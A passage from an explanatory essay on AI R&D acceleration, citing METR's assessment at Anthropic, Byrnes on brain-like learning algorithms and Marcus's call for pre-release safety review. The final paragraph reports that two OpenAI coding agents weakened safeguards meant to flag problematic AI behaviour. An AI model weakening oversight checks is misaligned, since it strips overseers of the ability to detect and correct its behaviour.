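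AI could shorten the search. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises its conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution probably accounts for most of the acceleration. At double speed, a discovery that would have taken 20 years would take ten. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

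Models are still poor at choosing research directions, which the search for a new paradigm requires. But a new learning algorithm is fairly easy to test once someone has thought of it, so agents that can run thousands of experiments may find one even if most of their ideas are bad. A missing component is therefore less reassuring if researchers can quickly recognise the right one when they try it.

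Byrnes gives a reason to think AI could be more dangerous if current systems are missing something than if they aren't. If the brain's learning algorithm is as efficient as it seems, a system built on it might need far less data and computing power than today's models and improve much faster, so the change would come with less warning. Safety methods developed for language models might not work on such a system.

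AI systems can also do harm while they still have these gaps. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its own coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An unreliable system is a hazard when people give it access to important software or trust its advice. This is largely why Marcus, who has doubted language models for years, also wants governments to regulate them. In May 2023 he told a US Senate hearing that AI systems should go through a safety review before wide release, as new medicines do.
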